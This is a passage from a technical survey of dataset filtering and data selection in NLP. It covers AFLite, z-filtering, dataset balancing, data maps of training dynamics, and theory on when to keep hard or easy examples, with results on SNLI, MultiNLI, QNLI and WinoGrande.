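|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.6% → 62.6% | 72.0% → 48.5% |
| MultiNLI | 90.3% → 66.2% | 60.3% → 44.4% |
| QNLI | 93.7% → 77.7% | 63.9% → 59.4% |
| ImageNet | 84.4% → 63.5% | |

(One version of the paper has the labels for MultiNLI and QNLI swapped in its table. The order here follows the paper's text, and it fits the 89.6% that Phang and colleagues report for the same model on MultiNLI.)

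The smaller training sets explain only a little of this. RoBERTa trained on a random 92,000 SNLI pairs still scores 88.3%, and EfficientNet-B7 trained on a random 40% of ImageNet scores 78.8%. The other five sixths of SNLI add only about four points of accuracy on SNLI's own test set, so much of the dataset is redundant for that purpose.

Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the original scores overestimated what models can do. The images that AFLite kept give some support to this, because they vary much more than the ones it deleted. They include a cocoon among the monarch butterflies and chickadees in unusual poses, and a model that recognises only the standard picture of a chickadee hasn't fully learned what one looks like.

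However, the drop alone doesn't measure how much models relied on shortcuts. If a teacher deletes every exam question that most students answer correctly, the average mark falls even if all the questions were fair. On QNLI, RoBERTa lost 16 points while the partial-input baseline lost only 4.5, so most of RoBERTa's drop must come from something other than cues in the answer sentence. It could come from cues that involve both parts of the input or from the loss of sound examples that the model had learned to solve.

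### The filtering model skews the ranking

A harder benchmark is useful for comparing models only if its ranking reflects their ability. Phang and colleagues tested this on four datasets, using 18 filtering models. They did not change how the evaluated models were trained, so any change in a score came from the test examples.

With a strong enough filter, the ranking of models on NLI became close to noise. Most of the 18 models score between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set. After filtering with the strongest of them, a large version of DeBERTa, scores on both MultiNLI and SNLI bunched between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places. The ranking was less noisy on two multiple-choice common-sense datasets, where stronger models still tended to score higher, but it also depended on which model had done the filtering.

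In the main SNLI result, RoBERTa was tested on a set filtered with its own embeddings, and models tend to rank lower on such sets. Its drop from 92.6% to 62.6% therefore probably overstates how hard the remaining pairs are for models in general. RoBERTa's 71.4% on the set filtered with BERT is a fairer figure in this respect, although that set is also larger.

Filtering also tends to keep examples on which people disagree. Each pair in the NLI validation sets has labels from five people, at least three of whom agree. Average agreement was high among the pairs deleted in the first round, whichever model did the filtering. Among the pairs that remained, it fell as the filtering model got stronger. Those pairs could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several models at once might spread the disadvantage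 more fairly, but they point out that it would still favor pairs on which people disagree, because every filtering model did.

### Auditing a benchmark before release

Brown and colleagues recently revived iterative pruning for visual benchmarks. They advise benchmark designers, not competitors, to "train on the test set" to look for exploitable patterns before release, because someone's model will eventually exploit them. An ordinary blind test, in which a model answers without the image, detects only what the model can already guess. Training on data made with the same question templates might teach it to guess much more.

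To measure this, they split the test questions into five parts, train a language model on the text of four, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn, so the model is never scored on questions it was trained on. Without seeing any video, the language model, Qwen2-7B, scored 24.7 on VSI-Bench before this training and 42.7 after it. On MMMU, a benchmark of knowledge-heavy questions from many disciplines, its multiple-choice score barely changed, from 34.2 to 33.6. GPT-4o still answers 52.3% of those questions correctly without the image, presumably using facts it learned in pretraining, so the test set contains little pattern for a filter to remove.

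When Brown and colleagues pruned 100 questions from MMMU, the gap between a model's scores with and without images widened from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Removing 100 questions at random gave gaps between 4.6 and 8.8, so the pruning had no detectable effect. On VSI-Bench, automated pruning beat random removal, but filters that the researchers wrote by hand for each type of question did better. When each method removed 54% of the questions, the hand-written filters widened the gap between scores with and without video to 16.7 points, compared with at most 14.7 for automated pruning. The hand-written filters lowered one model's score without video from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with video from 57.1 to 48.7.

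People who know a benchmark well can evidently still improve on an automatic filter, at least when the benchmark's questions come from templates. The hand-written filters also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their audit on the pruned version, and they acknowledge that pruning can create new patterns in the answers.

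### Does deletion remove the shortcut?

A word works as a shortcut when it appears more often with one label than with the others, so deleting examples removes the shortcut only if it evens out those proportions. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this idea by defining a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, each would have a probability of 0.5 given any one word. Gardner and colleagues consider language understanding such a task because meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" suggests a positive film review, but a competent reader wouldn't decide from that word alone, since the sentence might be negated or sarcastic.

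They model human bias as selective rejection. Suppose that people start from unbiased examples, but when "amazing" appears in a negative review they discard it with probability r and draw another. All of the positive examples with the word survive, and a share 1 − r of the negative ones do. The probability that a review containing "amazing" is positive is then:

P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

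With r = 0 this is 0.5. If people discard half of the negative examples, it rises to 0.67, and if they discard 90%, to 0.91. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias as it was. More data only makes the bias easier to detect, which Gardner and colleagues do with a standard test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

p̂ is the observed share of one label among the n appearances of a word, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for SNLI. If a word appears 90 times and 40% of those appearances are in examples labeled "neutral", z is about 1.3, which could easily be chance. With the same percentage over 9,000 appearances, z is about 13, well above the threshold of roughly 5 for testing SNLI's 28,000 different words at once.

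By this test, a very large number of words in SNLI are artifacts. They include "nobody" and "cat", but also ordinary words such as "to" and "for", which are associated with the neutral label, and "near", which is associated with entailment. Models learn these associations. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI, gave it single-word inputs, and compared the 50 words most associated with each label with the 50 least associated. The model's average probability for the label differed between the two groups by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers concede that single-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats those words in a sentence.

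This creates two difficulties for filtering. When a common word is slightly correlated with a label, the correlation is spread over thousands of sentences, few of which are predictable from that word alone. When the correlation is extreme, deleting examples may remove the word along with the bias. Nearly every SNLI hypothesis with "nobody" is a contradiction, for example, so there are hardly any counterexamples. Gardner and colleagues find it "somewhat unsatisfying" to discard whole examples because of one feature, and warn that a filter could in effect remove "nobody" from the dataset. AFLite reduces this risk somewhat by rescoring examples repeatedly, because it stops removing examples on account of a word once the word no longer predicts the label. But if a word has no counterexamples, it may keep predicting the label until almost every example containing it is gone.

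Gardner and colleagues' own data provide the best answer to the worry about words that lean slightly toward one label. They applied their artifact test to the SNLI examples that data maps class as ambiguous, meaning that a model's confidence in their labels varied a lot during training. They balanced the labels and compared these examples with a random sample of the same size, because any small dataset has fewer detectable artifacts. The ambiguous examples had far fewer artifacts than the random sample, with reductions in both slight and extreme leanings. A filter that doesn't examine individual words can therefore still reduce their influence.

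This test was not run on data filtered by AFLite. The nearest evidence is that RoBERTa's hypothesis-only accuracy fell from 72.0% on SNLI to 48.5% on filtered SNLI, compared with 70.4% on a random subset of the same size. A classifier that uses only associations between words and labels fell from 54.5% to 41.9%. Both would score about 33% if the three labels were equally common and all such cues were gone. But AFLite leaves the labels unbalanced, so some of the accuracy above 33% may come from guessing the most common label. The cues are clearly weaker, but we can't tell from these figures how much of them is left.

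### Adding counterexamples

If a dataset lacks examples that go against a shortcut, one can write them instead of deleting the examples that follow it. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) combines this approach with a more selective filter. This method, z-filtering, builds a new dataset in batches and uses the z statistic to track which features have become most associated with each label. It rejects an example only if the example contains a feature associated with its own label. Once "nobody" becomes associated with contradiction, the filter rejects further contradictions with that word but still accepts an entailed hypothesis that contains it.

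The language model GPT-2 generated the additional examples. At first, its output for SNLI resembled the crowdworkers' writing so closely that z-filtering rejected about 85% of it. Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to avoid the telltale features and used an NLI model to discard examples whose labels looked wrong. They combined the new examples with the originals in several ways and trained BERT on the resulting datasets. SNLI-hard is the part of the SNLI test set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

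| Training data | Pairs | SNLI test | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,367 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Original, plus filtered new pairs | 1,142,475 | 90.7% | 81.8% |
| Filtered original, plus filtered new pairs | 927,906 | 88.1% | 82.8% |

Adding examples while keeping all the originals raised the hard score by 1.4 points without lowering the ordinary one. Also filtering the originals raised the hard score by another point but lowered the score on the full test by 2.6. Wu and colleagues, who worked on SNLI and MultiNLI, report gains of up to 13.3 points on tests of syntactic shortcuts such as HANS.

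The disadvantage of z-filtering is that someone has to list the features. Wu and colleagues used single words, word pairs, length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. Those predictions can capture cues that nobody has named, as long as they are in the hypothesis. AFLite needs no such list, but it can't distinguish features that should matter from those that shouldn't.

### How far balancing should go

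Both approaches try to make simple features uninformative. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that this is bound to fail, because too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful signal.

Four one-line film reviews illustrate the problem. "Good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the words "good", "bad" and "not" appears once with each label, so the set passes Gardner and colleagues' test for single words. The pair "not good" still predicts a negative review perfectly, largely because of what it means. Treating it as a shortcut would mean adding positive reviews that contain it, such as "not good but great", and then doing the same for the longer phrases that become predictive. If no phrase of any length were informative, a model could learn nothing from the dataset.

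Gardner and colleagues accept that deciding which features count as simple is somewhat arbitrary, though they consider single words an uncontroversial place to start. They also accept that a correlation can be useful or harmful depending on the purpose. Someone who wants to sort real film reviews accurately should let the model use "amazing", because the word usually goes with praise, but a test of whether a model understands how people express opinions has to control for it. The case for balancing is therefore stronger for test sets, where it prevents a model from scoring well on the word alone, than for training sets, where it teaches the model to ignore evidence that is often right.

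## How data maps sort examples by training dynamics

A data map gives each example two scores, whereas AFLite gives it one, and a map doesn't delete any examples by itself. Both scores are training dynamics, meaning statistics of how a model treats an example over the course of training. To draw a map, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa once on a whole dataset for five or six epochs (passes through the training set). After each epoch, they measured the probability the model gave to each example's recorded label.

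### Confidence, variability and correctness

Confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation. For example i and a run of E epochs:

confidence: μᵢ = (1/E) × Σₑ pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

variability: σᵢ = √[ (1/E) × Σₑ (pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ) − μᵢ)² ]

Here xᵢ is the input, yᵢ is its recorded label, and pₑ is the model's probability at the end of epoch e. A third statistic, correctness, is the share of epochs in which the recorded label gets the highest probability. It is coarser than confidence because it can take only seven values in a run of six epochs.

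Three made-up NLI examples show how the numbers behave over five epochs.

| Probability of the recorded label | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 5/5 | easy-to-learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.35, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 3/5 or 4/5 | ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0/5 | hard-to-learn |

The correctness of the second example depends on the third epoch. With three possible labels, a probability of 0.35 is the highest only if neither of the other two labels gets more.

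All three statistics use the recorded label, even if it is wrong. *SOI Matters* (2025) instead defines confidence as the average of the model's highest probability, whichever label receives it. If the model in the last row of the table put nearly all of the remaining probability on one other label, this definition would give a confidence of about 0.94, and the example would look easy. So two maps with the same axis names can disagree about examples that a model persistently gets wrong.

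### Why the map is curved

Swayamdipta and colleagues plot variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. The points form a curve that bulges to the right. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) call this shape an inverted C in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*.

Part of this shape is arithmetic. A probability p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never larger than p. The variance is the mean of p² minus the square of the mean, which gives:

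σ² = mean(p²) − μ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

A confidence of 0.96 limits variability to about 0.20, while a confidence of 0.5 allows it to reach 0.5. On the map, this limit is a half circle. An example reaches it only if the model gives the correct label a probability of either 0 or 1 at every epoch.

The limit explains why the top right and bottom right corners are empty, but it doesn't require examples to lie near the arc. If a model gave a label a probability of 0.5 after every epoch, that example would be halfway up the left edge. Lago and colleagues also mapped a set of tweets that can each have several emotion labels. When they averaged the probabilities of each tweet's labels before computing variability, the inverted C disappeared, probably because averaging smooths out the changes between epochs.

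Neither the mean nor the standard deviation depends on the order of the epochs. If the second example's probabilities had been 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90, it would be at the same point on the map, even though the model would have learned it steadily. "Ambiguous" therefore covers both examples on which the model goes back and forth and examples it learns late.

### The maps of SNLI and WinoGrande

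Most of SNLI is easy-to-learn. WinoGrande's map has a similar shape but far fewer hard-to-learn examples, perhaps because other workers had checked its questions. The examples below come from the two maps, with the texts shortened.

| Region | Dataset | Example | Recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-learn | SNLI | Four musicians play on the street. / A kid in a car goes through a drive-thru. | contradiction |
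| Easy-to-learn | WinoGrande | The man bought roses, not carnations, because the ___ were more beautiful. | roses |
| Ambiguous | SNLI | A smiling woman in a blue apron stands by some boxes. / The woman is wearing a red dress. | neutral |
| Ambiguous | WinoGrande | The dog ran to Leslie and away from Lawrence because ___ had soap for its bath. | Lawrence |
| Hard-to-learn | SNLI | A group of men drive a blue car on the track. / One woman is driving the blue car. | entailment |
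| Hard-to-learn | WinoGrande | Amy's handwriting was neat and Cynthia's was sloppy because ___ was careless. | Amy |

The two ambiguous examples take some thought. A woman can wear a red dress under a blue apron, and answering the question about the dog requires knowing that many dogs dislike baths. The two hard-to-learn examples are mislabeled, which is common in that region of the map.

Swayamdipta and colleagues also mapped SNLI's development set and found that agreement among its five labelers rose with confidence. Among examples with similar confidence, variability added little information about agreement. They suggest that confidence reflects uncertainty in the example itself, while variability reflects the model's own uncertainty. As a check, they compared both measures with estimates from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to see how much its predictions change.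 The correlations were about 0.45 for confidence and 0.39 for variability, which is moderate support for this interpretation.

### Regions without natural borders

The points on a data map form a continuous cloud, and researchers decide where to divide it. A common rule, also used in *FTFT* (Du, Gatt and Nguyen, 2023), labels the third of examples with the highest variability ambiguous and the third with the lowest confidence hard-to-learn. An example can belong to both groups, and examples in neither are labeled easy. Under this rule, a third of any dataset is ambiguous, however clear its examples are. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) instead takes the most extreme 10% for each region. The chosen cutoff therefore sets the share of "ambiguous" examples, and comparing that share between studies makes sense only if they used the same cutoff.

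A data map also depends on which epochs it covers. Swayamdipta and colleagues used all of them, including the first. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) mapped images of digits using only the last five of 40 epochs, because they were interested in how training settles down. An image that a model learned gradually over the first 30 epochs would look easy on their map but ambiguous on a map of the whole run.

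The coordinates are fairly stable when the model and settings are fixed. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on WinoGrande with five random seeds, and the average correlation between runs was 0.75 or higher for both confidence and variability. That is enough to trust the map's overall layout, but an example near a cutoff could easily change region with a new seed.

Changing the architecture moves more examples. Maps of SNLI drawn with BERT, with the older ESIM and LSTM networks, or with a model that uses only which words occur all have the same general shape. The weaker models' regions are less distinct, and an example may fall in different regions for different models. Lago and colleagues compared RoBERTa with three other models, one built on Llama 3.1, using a dataset of film-review sentences. Most differences in an example's coordinates were small, but they followed a pattern for sentences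 that a language model had written. Lago and colleagues take this as a sign that some synthetic examples are easier or harder for particular architectures.

Lago and colleagues also tried to generate examples in a chosen region of the data map by showing language models some ambiguous examples and asking for more. This had no consistent effect on which region the new examples fell in. Ambiguity here depends on a model's training run, and a language model may not be able to recognise it from the text.

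### Where a map and AFLite disagree

Confidence measures how well a model fits an example it was trained on, while AFLite's predictability score comes from linear classifiers that weren't trained on the example. The two measures can give different results for the same example.

Whether an example looks easy depends partly on the strength of the model. In Le Bras and colleagues' experiment with concentric rings, AFLite would tend to keep points without planted features, because a linear classifier can only guess their labels. A model that can draw curved boundaries would soon learn most of these points, so its data map would show them as easy.

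AFLite and data maps can also disagree because of memorization. If a pair is mislabeled, AFLite's classifiers keep choosing the sensible label, so the pair's predictability score stays near 0. RoBERTa sees the wrong label in every epoch and may eventually memorize it. If the probability it assigns to that label climbs from 0.05 to 0.90, the pair becomes ambiguous on the map. AFLite keeps the pair whether or not RoBERTa memorizes the label, and it cannot distinguish probable errors from examples that are merely difficult, whereas a map at least separates many of them.

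*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* points out that a researcher can remove the effect of memorization by drawing the map on held-out data. The model trains on other examples, and its probabilities for the held-out ones go into the same formulas.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) sorts examples by whether a deliberately weak model is confident and right, confident and wrong, or uncertain. On a data map made from the same weak model, the confident correct predictions are in the easy-to-learn region, the confident errors are in the hard-to-learn region, and the uncertain cases are mostly in the ambiguous region. This is little evidence of how a weak model's predictions would correspond to a strong model's map.

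### Forgetting events, area under the margin and EL2N

Another measure of training dynamics counts forgetting events, which occur when a model gets an example right after one epoch and wrong after a later one. Unlike variability, this count depends on the order of the values. If the task had two labels, the ambiguous example in the first table would have a forgetting event when the probability of its correct label fell from 0.80 to 0.35, but the same five values in rising order would have none.

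The area under the margin is the average, over training, of the recorded label's raw score minus the highest raw score of any other label. Raw scores are the model's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. They have no upper limit, so this average can still separate examples whose recorded labels all have probabilities close to 1. Researchers have used both this measure and forgetting events to look for mislabeled examples.

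EL2N measures the error early in training. It is the length of the vector of differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the rest. With two labels, this equals √2 × (1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the recorded label. After the first epoch, the three examples in the table would score 0.14, 1.13 and 1.34. The easy example has a clearly lower score. The other two score about the same, although the model later learns one of them at least some of the time and never learns the other. An early score takes less compute because it leaves out the rest of the run, but a data map uses the rest of the run to separate those two examples.

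### The cost of a map, and borrowing one from a smaller model

Building a data map usually requires a full training run on all of the data before any compute can be saved by training on less. Du and colleagues measured the compute required on MultiNLI with the large version of DeBERTa. Building a map and then training on the most ambiguous third of the data, using the same model for both, took twice as much compute as normal training because the second run took as many steps as the first.

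They then used other models to make the data map. The final model in every row of the table is large DeBERTa, and only the source of its training data changes. The last column gives its accuracy on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI.

| Model that drew the map | That model's accuracy on MultiNLI | Total cost | Final model's accuracy, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all data) | | 100 | 59.9 / 45.1 / 42.1 |
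| DeBERTa, large | 91.2% | 200 | 59.0 / 46.1 / 41.9 |
| DeBERTa, small | 87.8% | 114 | 60.1 / 46.2 / 41.5 |
| BERT, large | 86.3% | 213 | 62.0 / 48.6 / 44.7 |
| ELECTRA, small | 82.1% | 105 | 50.7 / 39.9 / 37.1 |
| TinyBERT | 67.3% | 101 | 42.5 / 34.4 / 33.6 |

Small DeBERTa's map works about as well as large DeBERTa's. The ambiguous sets selected with different sizes of DeBERTa overlap almost as much as those selected with one size and different seeds. Maps from the two weakest models harm the final model, but a test on MultiNLI wouldn't reveal this, since the final model still scores 90.8% there with ELECTRA's map.

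Du and colleagues attribute the failures to what a weak model learns. A strong model fits the easy examples almost at once, so their probabilities are high from the first epoch. The examples whose probabilities vary most are the difficult ones, which it learns gradually. TinyBERT takes the whole run to learn the easy examples, so their probabilities vary most, and it never learns the difficult ones. Its "ambiguous" third is therefore full of easy examples. A small easy region is a sign of this problem that researchers can check for before training the large model. With cutoffs of 50% instead of a third, the easy region can contain at most half of the data, which happens when the other two regions coincide. It contained 46.7% of the data on the map from the base version of DeBERTa and less than 20% on TinyBERT's.

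FTFT, the method Du and colleagues propose, combines a small model's map with stopping the large model's training early. With small DeBERTa, this lowers total training compute to 52, with accuracies of 59.4, 45.8 and 42.4. These accuracies are very close to those from normal training, so the benefit here is the reduction in compute. Some of that reduction comes from early stopping, which on the full data uses 67 and reaches accuracies of 59.2, 44.4 and 40.3.

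The same examples also tend to be difficult for generative language models of different sizes. Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, ranked examples by the share of each example's learning that happens in the first epoch. They compared different models' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.52 between OPT models with 350 million and 13 billion parameters, which means that the two models put about 76% of all pairs of examples in the same order. It was 0.78, or about 89% of pairs, between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The smaller model's selections matched the larger one's less well when they included only a few percent of the data.

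In *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024) keep each example's whole sequence of losses (the negative log probabilities of the recorded answer) instead of reducing it to a mean and a deviation. They record these sequences from a model with as few as 70 million parameters, group examples whose losses rise and fall together, and draw equally from each group to train models with up to 7 billion. Models trained on 11% of a large collection of maths problems, chosen this way, matched models trained on all of it. Because S2L selects for variety rather than difficulty, this result supports using one model's training dynamics to choose data for another, but not preferring any region of the map.

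### Language models that see the data only once or twice

Developers often fine-tune a language model for only one or two epochs, which gives a data map few measurements per example. Variability is zero for every example after one epoch, and after two it is half the difference between the probabilities the model assigned to the correct label in each epoch.

A longer training run is sometimes reasonable. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments with 8-billion-parameter models in which early stopping based on held-out loss would have ended training after about two epochs, but a judge's ratings of the models' answers held steady or rose through eight. Where that is true, a developer can train long enough to draw an ordinary data map. Swayamdipta and colleagues also suggest recording probabilities every few steps within an epoch, ignoring the first steps,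 before training has stabilised.

Mekala and colleagues' measure is based on perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the recorded response a higher probability. Their learning percentage is the drop in perplexity during the first epoch divided by the drop over the whole run. If an example's perplexity starts at 20, falls to 8 after one epoch and ends at 5, the learning percentage is 12/15, or 80%, which suggests the example is easy. Another version divides by the starting perplexity instead, giving 12/20, or 60%, and requires only one epoch of training. The two versions' rankings agree moderately, with a Kendall's tau of 0.53 to 0.64.

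Long responses can also distort difficulty scores. *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2023) applies data maps to tasks where the model writes out a sequence, and finds that the hard-to-learn examples are longer than average, so a difficulty score can partly measure length. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* that the loss on a full chain of reasoning, which can run to 91,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly reflects noise and style. They use only the first 100 tokens, where a model usually restates the problem.

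Jin and colleagues also avoid training to measure difficulty. They add random noise to the pretrained model's weights until its loss on those tokens is two to three times as high, then treat the examples with the highest loss as difficult. On a set of medical questions, this measure agreed better with another language model's difficulty ratings than response length did. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) similarly computes losses from as little as the first 5% of each chain of reasoning. These methods can rank examples by difficulty and group similar ones, but they don't follow an example through training, so they have no direct equivalent of the ambiguous region.

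It is also uncertain how much of the evidence from classifiers applies to language models. *Identifying Noise in Human-Created Datasets using Training Dynamics from Generative Models* reports that methods for finding wrong labels with models like BERT don't carry over directly to models that generate text word by word, because the two kinds of model learn differently. *Rethinking Data Selection* finds that difficulty scores, which had shown promise for small classifiers, are ineffective for choosing data to fine-tune large language models on generative tasks. In its title, the paper recommends coverage, which is how much of the range of possible inputs the chosen examples represent.

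## What happens when a model trains on only part of the map

To find out what each region contributes, Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked a dataset's examples by their training dynamics and trained a fresh copy of RoBERTa on only the top third. They compared the results with training on all of the data and on a random third.

### Results on WinoGrande

For WinoGrande, the in-distribution test uses 1,268 validation questions. The out-of-distribution test uses 424 questions from the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), the expert-written set that WinoGrande is modeled on. The figures are averages over three random seeds, with the standard deviation after ±.

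| Training data | WinoGrande (%) | WSC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 40,399 questions | 79.7 ± 0.2 | 86.0 ± 0.1 |
| Random third | 73.3 ± 1.3 | 85.6 ± 0.4 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 ± 0.5 | 83.9 ± 0.5 |
| Third chosen by forgetting events | 75.5 ± 1.3 | 84.8 ± 0.7 |
| Third chosen by AFLite | 76.8 ± 0.8 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9 ± 1.3 | 87.2 ± 0.7 |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7 ± 0.4 | 87.6 ± 0.6 |

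Training on the highest-confidence third of the examples gives the worst results in the table on both tests, below a random third. The ambiguous third gives the best results of any third, and on WSC it beats the full dataset.

The gains on WSC are small, however. The ambiguous third leads the full data by 1.6 points, or about seven questions, and AFLite by one point, or about four. With only 424 questions, a score near 87% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. That somewhat overstates the uncertainty in these leads, because every model answered the same questions, but a different set of 424 could easily change the order of the top few rows. The in-distribution result is clearer. The ambiguous third beats a random third by 5.4 points and comes within a point of the full dataset.

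### Results on NLI and question answering

Swayamdipta and colleagues repeated the comparison on SNLI, MultiNLI and QNLI. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy on the dataset's own test or validation set. The second is accuracy on an out-of-distribution test, which is NLI Diagnostics for SNLI and MultiNLI and Adversarial SQuAD for QNLI.

| Training data | SNLI (%) | MultiNLI (%) | QNLI (%) |
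|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0 / 61.8 | 90.2 / 65.0 | 93.7 / 81.7 |
| Random third | 91.3 / 60.4 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 92.7 / 78.3 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 91.8 / 62.0 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2 / 63.5 | 90.1 / 66.9 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

Training on the ambiguous third again gives the best out-of-distribution results, 1.7 to 2.2 points above training on the full data, with almost no loss in distribution. Training on the hard-to-learn third also does at least slightly better than training on the full data. The two subsets can share examples, which may partly explain why their scores are close.

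The NLI gains are weaker evidence than they look. NLI Diagnostics has about 1,100 examples, so 1.7 points is about 19 examples. The NLI figures are also the best of three seeds, not averages. Reporting the best run favors whichever training set produces the most variable results, and the published figures don't show how large this effect is. The gain after training on SNLI also varied by category, with accuracy rising from 54.6% to 58.5% on word meaning but staying at 67.9% on predicate-argument structure.

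The QNLI result is the most convincing of the three. It is an average over seeds, the test set has 5,324 examples, and the gain of 2.2 points is several times the standard deviation between runs. Training on a random third of the data lowered the score by 3.4 points compared with the full data, so the choice of examples made a difference of 5.6 points.

### Small ambiguous subsets fail completely

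Training on only the most ambiguous examples can fail when the subset is too small. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested subsets of WinoGrande ranging from the most ambiguous 50% of examples down to the most ambiguous 1%. Subsets of 25% or more worked well, but with 17% or less the model stayed at chance level, even after they restarted training with different random seeds.

A lack of data doesn't explain this, because random subsets of the same sizes produced working models until they shrank to 1% of the dataset, where training failed. Above that size, accuracy declined gradually as the subsets got smaller. The model learned something from a random 5% of the dataset, about 2,000 questions, but nothing from the roughly 6,900 most ambiguous questions.

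Swayamdipta and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the 17% subset, roughly 700 questions, with easy-to-learn ones. The model started learning again and did better on WinoGrande than a model trained on a random subset of the same size. Replacing too many questions lowered accuracy. On WSC, the out-of-distribution test, the earlier advantage was gone, and the mixed subsets only matched the random subset or did worse. Swayamdipta and colleagues left the best mix for small datasets as an open problem.

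This result shows that deleting too many easy examples can make training fail, but keeping only 17% of the data doesn't always do so. AFLite's stricter version of SNLI also keeps about 17% of the original pairs, and RoBERTa still learned from it, scoring 62.6% on a test set filtered the same way. That subset contains 92,000 pairs, more than ten times the size of the WinoGrande subset on which training failed. AFLite also selects by a different measure, so it may keep more pairs that are easy for RoBERTa.

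### Why the best choice depends on the amount of data

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) develops a theory of when to keep hard examples and when to keep easy ones. It studies the perceptron, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its input features and picks one of two classes based on whether the sum is positive or negative. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights supplies the correct labels, and a "student" perceptron is trained on the labeled examples to reproduce the teacher's rule. An example is easy if it lies far from the boundary between the teacher's two classes and hard if it lies close to it.

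The amount of data is measured relative to the size of the model:

α = number of training examples / number of weights

The theory predicts that when α is small, keeping the hardest examples is worse than keeping a random subset, and keeping the easiest is better. When α is large, keeping the hardest is much better than keeping a random subset. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples show the rough shape of the rule and hard ones show its fine detail. A student with little data hasn't yet learned the rough shape, so the detail doesn't help it much.

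A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there are 100 features, each a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the student has only ten examples. It forms its weights by adding up the inputs, after reversing the signs of those with a negative label. Each example moves the weights in the teacher's direction by that example's distance from the boundary. It also moves them at random in the other 99 directions, and after ten examples these random movements add up to a length of about √(10 × 99), or 31.

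If the ten examples are easy, with a distance of 1.5 each, the student has moved 15 units in the right direction. The angle between its weights and the teacher's is about 65°. The error rate is this angle divided by 180°, or 36%. If the examples are hard, with a distance of 0.1 each, the student has moved one unit in the right direction. The angle is 88° and the error rate is 49%, almost the same as guessing.

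With plenty of data, hard examples become more useful than easy ones. The student's weights already point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's, so the student classifies any easy example correctly and learns almost nothing from another one. Only hard examples, which lie near the boundary, can distinguish the teacher's rule from nearly identical rules.

Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal in a neural network. They trained a ResNet18 on different amounts of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked the images by EL2N, the measure of error early in training. Training on the hard images worked better when they started with a lot of data, and training on the easy ones worked better when they started with little.

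The theory suggests a reason for the WinoGrande failure, but it fits only loosely. A perceptron trained on too few hard examples does poorly, whereas RoBERTa didn't learn at all, which looks like a failure of the training process. The ratio α is also a poor guide for a pretrained model. RoBERTa has hundreds of millions of weights, so every dataset in these experiments would count as tiny, yet training on the ambiguous third worked well on all four. Pretraining probably provides much of the rough knowledge that a model would otherwise get from easy examples. Sorscher and colleagues found that an image model pretrained on a large dataset could be fine-tuned on only 10% of CIFAR-10 and still match or exceed its accuracy after fine-tuning on the full set. WinoGrande is harder for RoBERTa, which gets a fifth of the questions wrong even after training on the full dataset, so the model may still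 have more to learn from easy examples there.

### Limits on how much to delete

The perceptron theory also explains why someone would want to delete data they already have. With randomly chosen examples, the perceptron's error falls in proportion to 1/α, so halving the error takes twice as much data. Each new example adds less information than the one before it. If developers keep only the hardest examples, and keep a smaller fraction of the original dataset as it grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number kept. Keeping a fixed fraction gives only a temporary advantage, after which the error again falls in proportion to 1/α.

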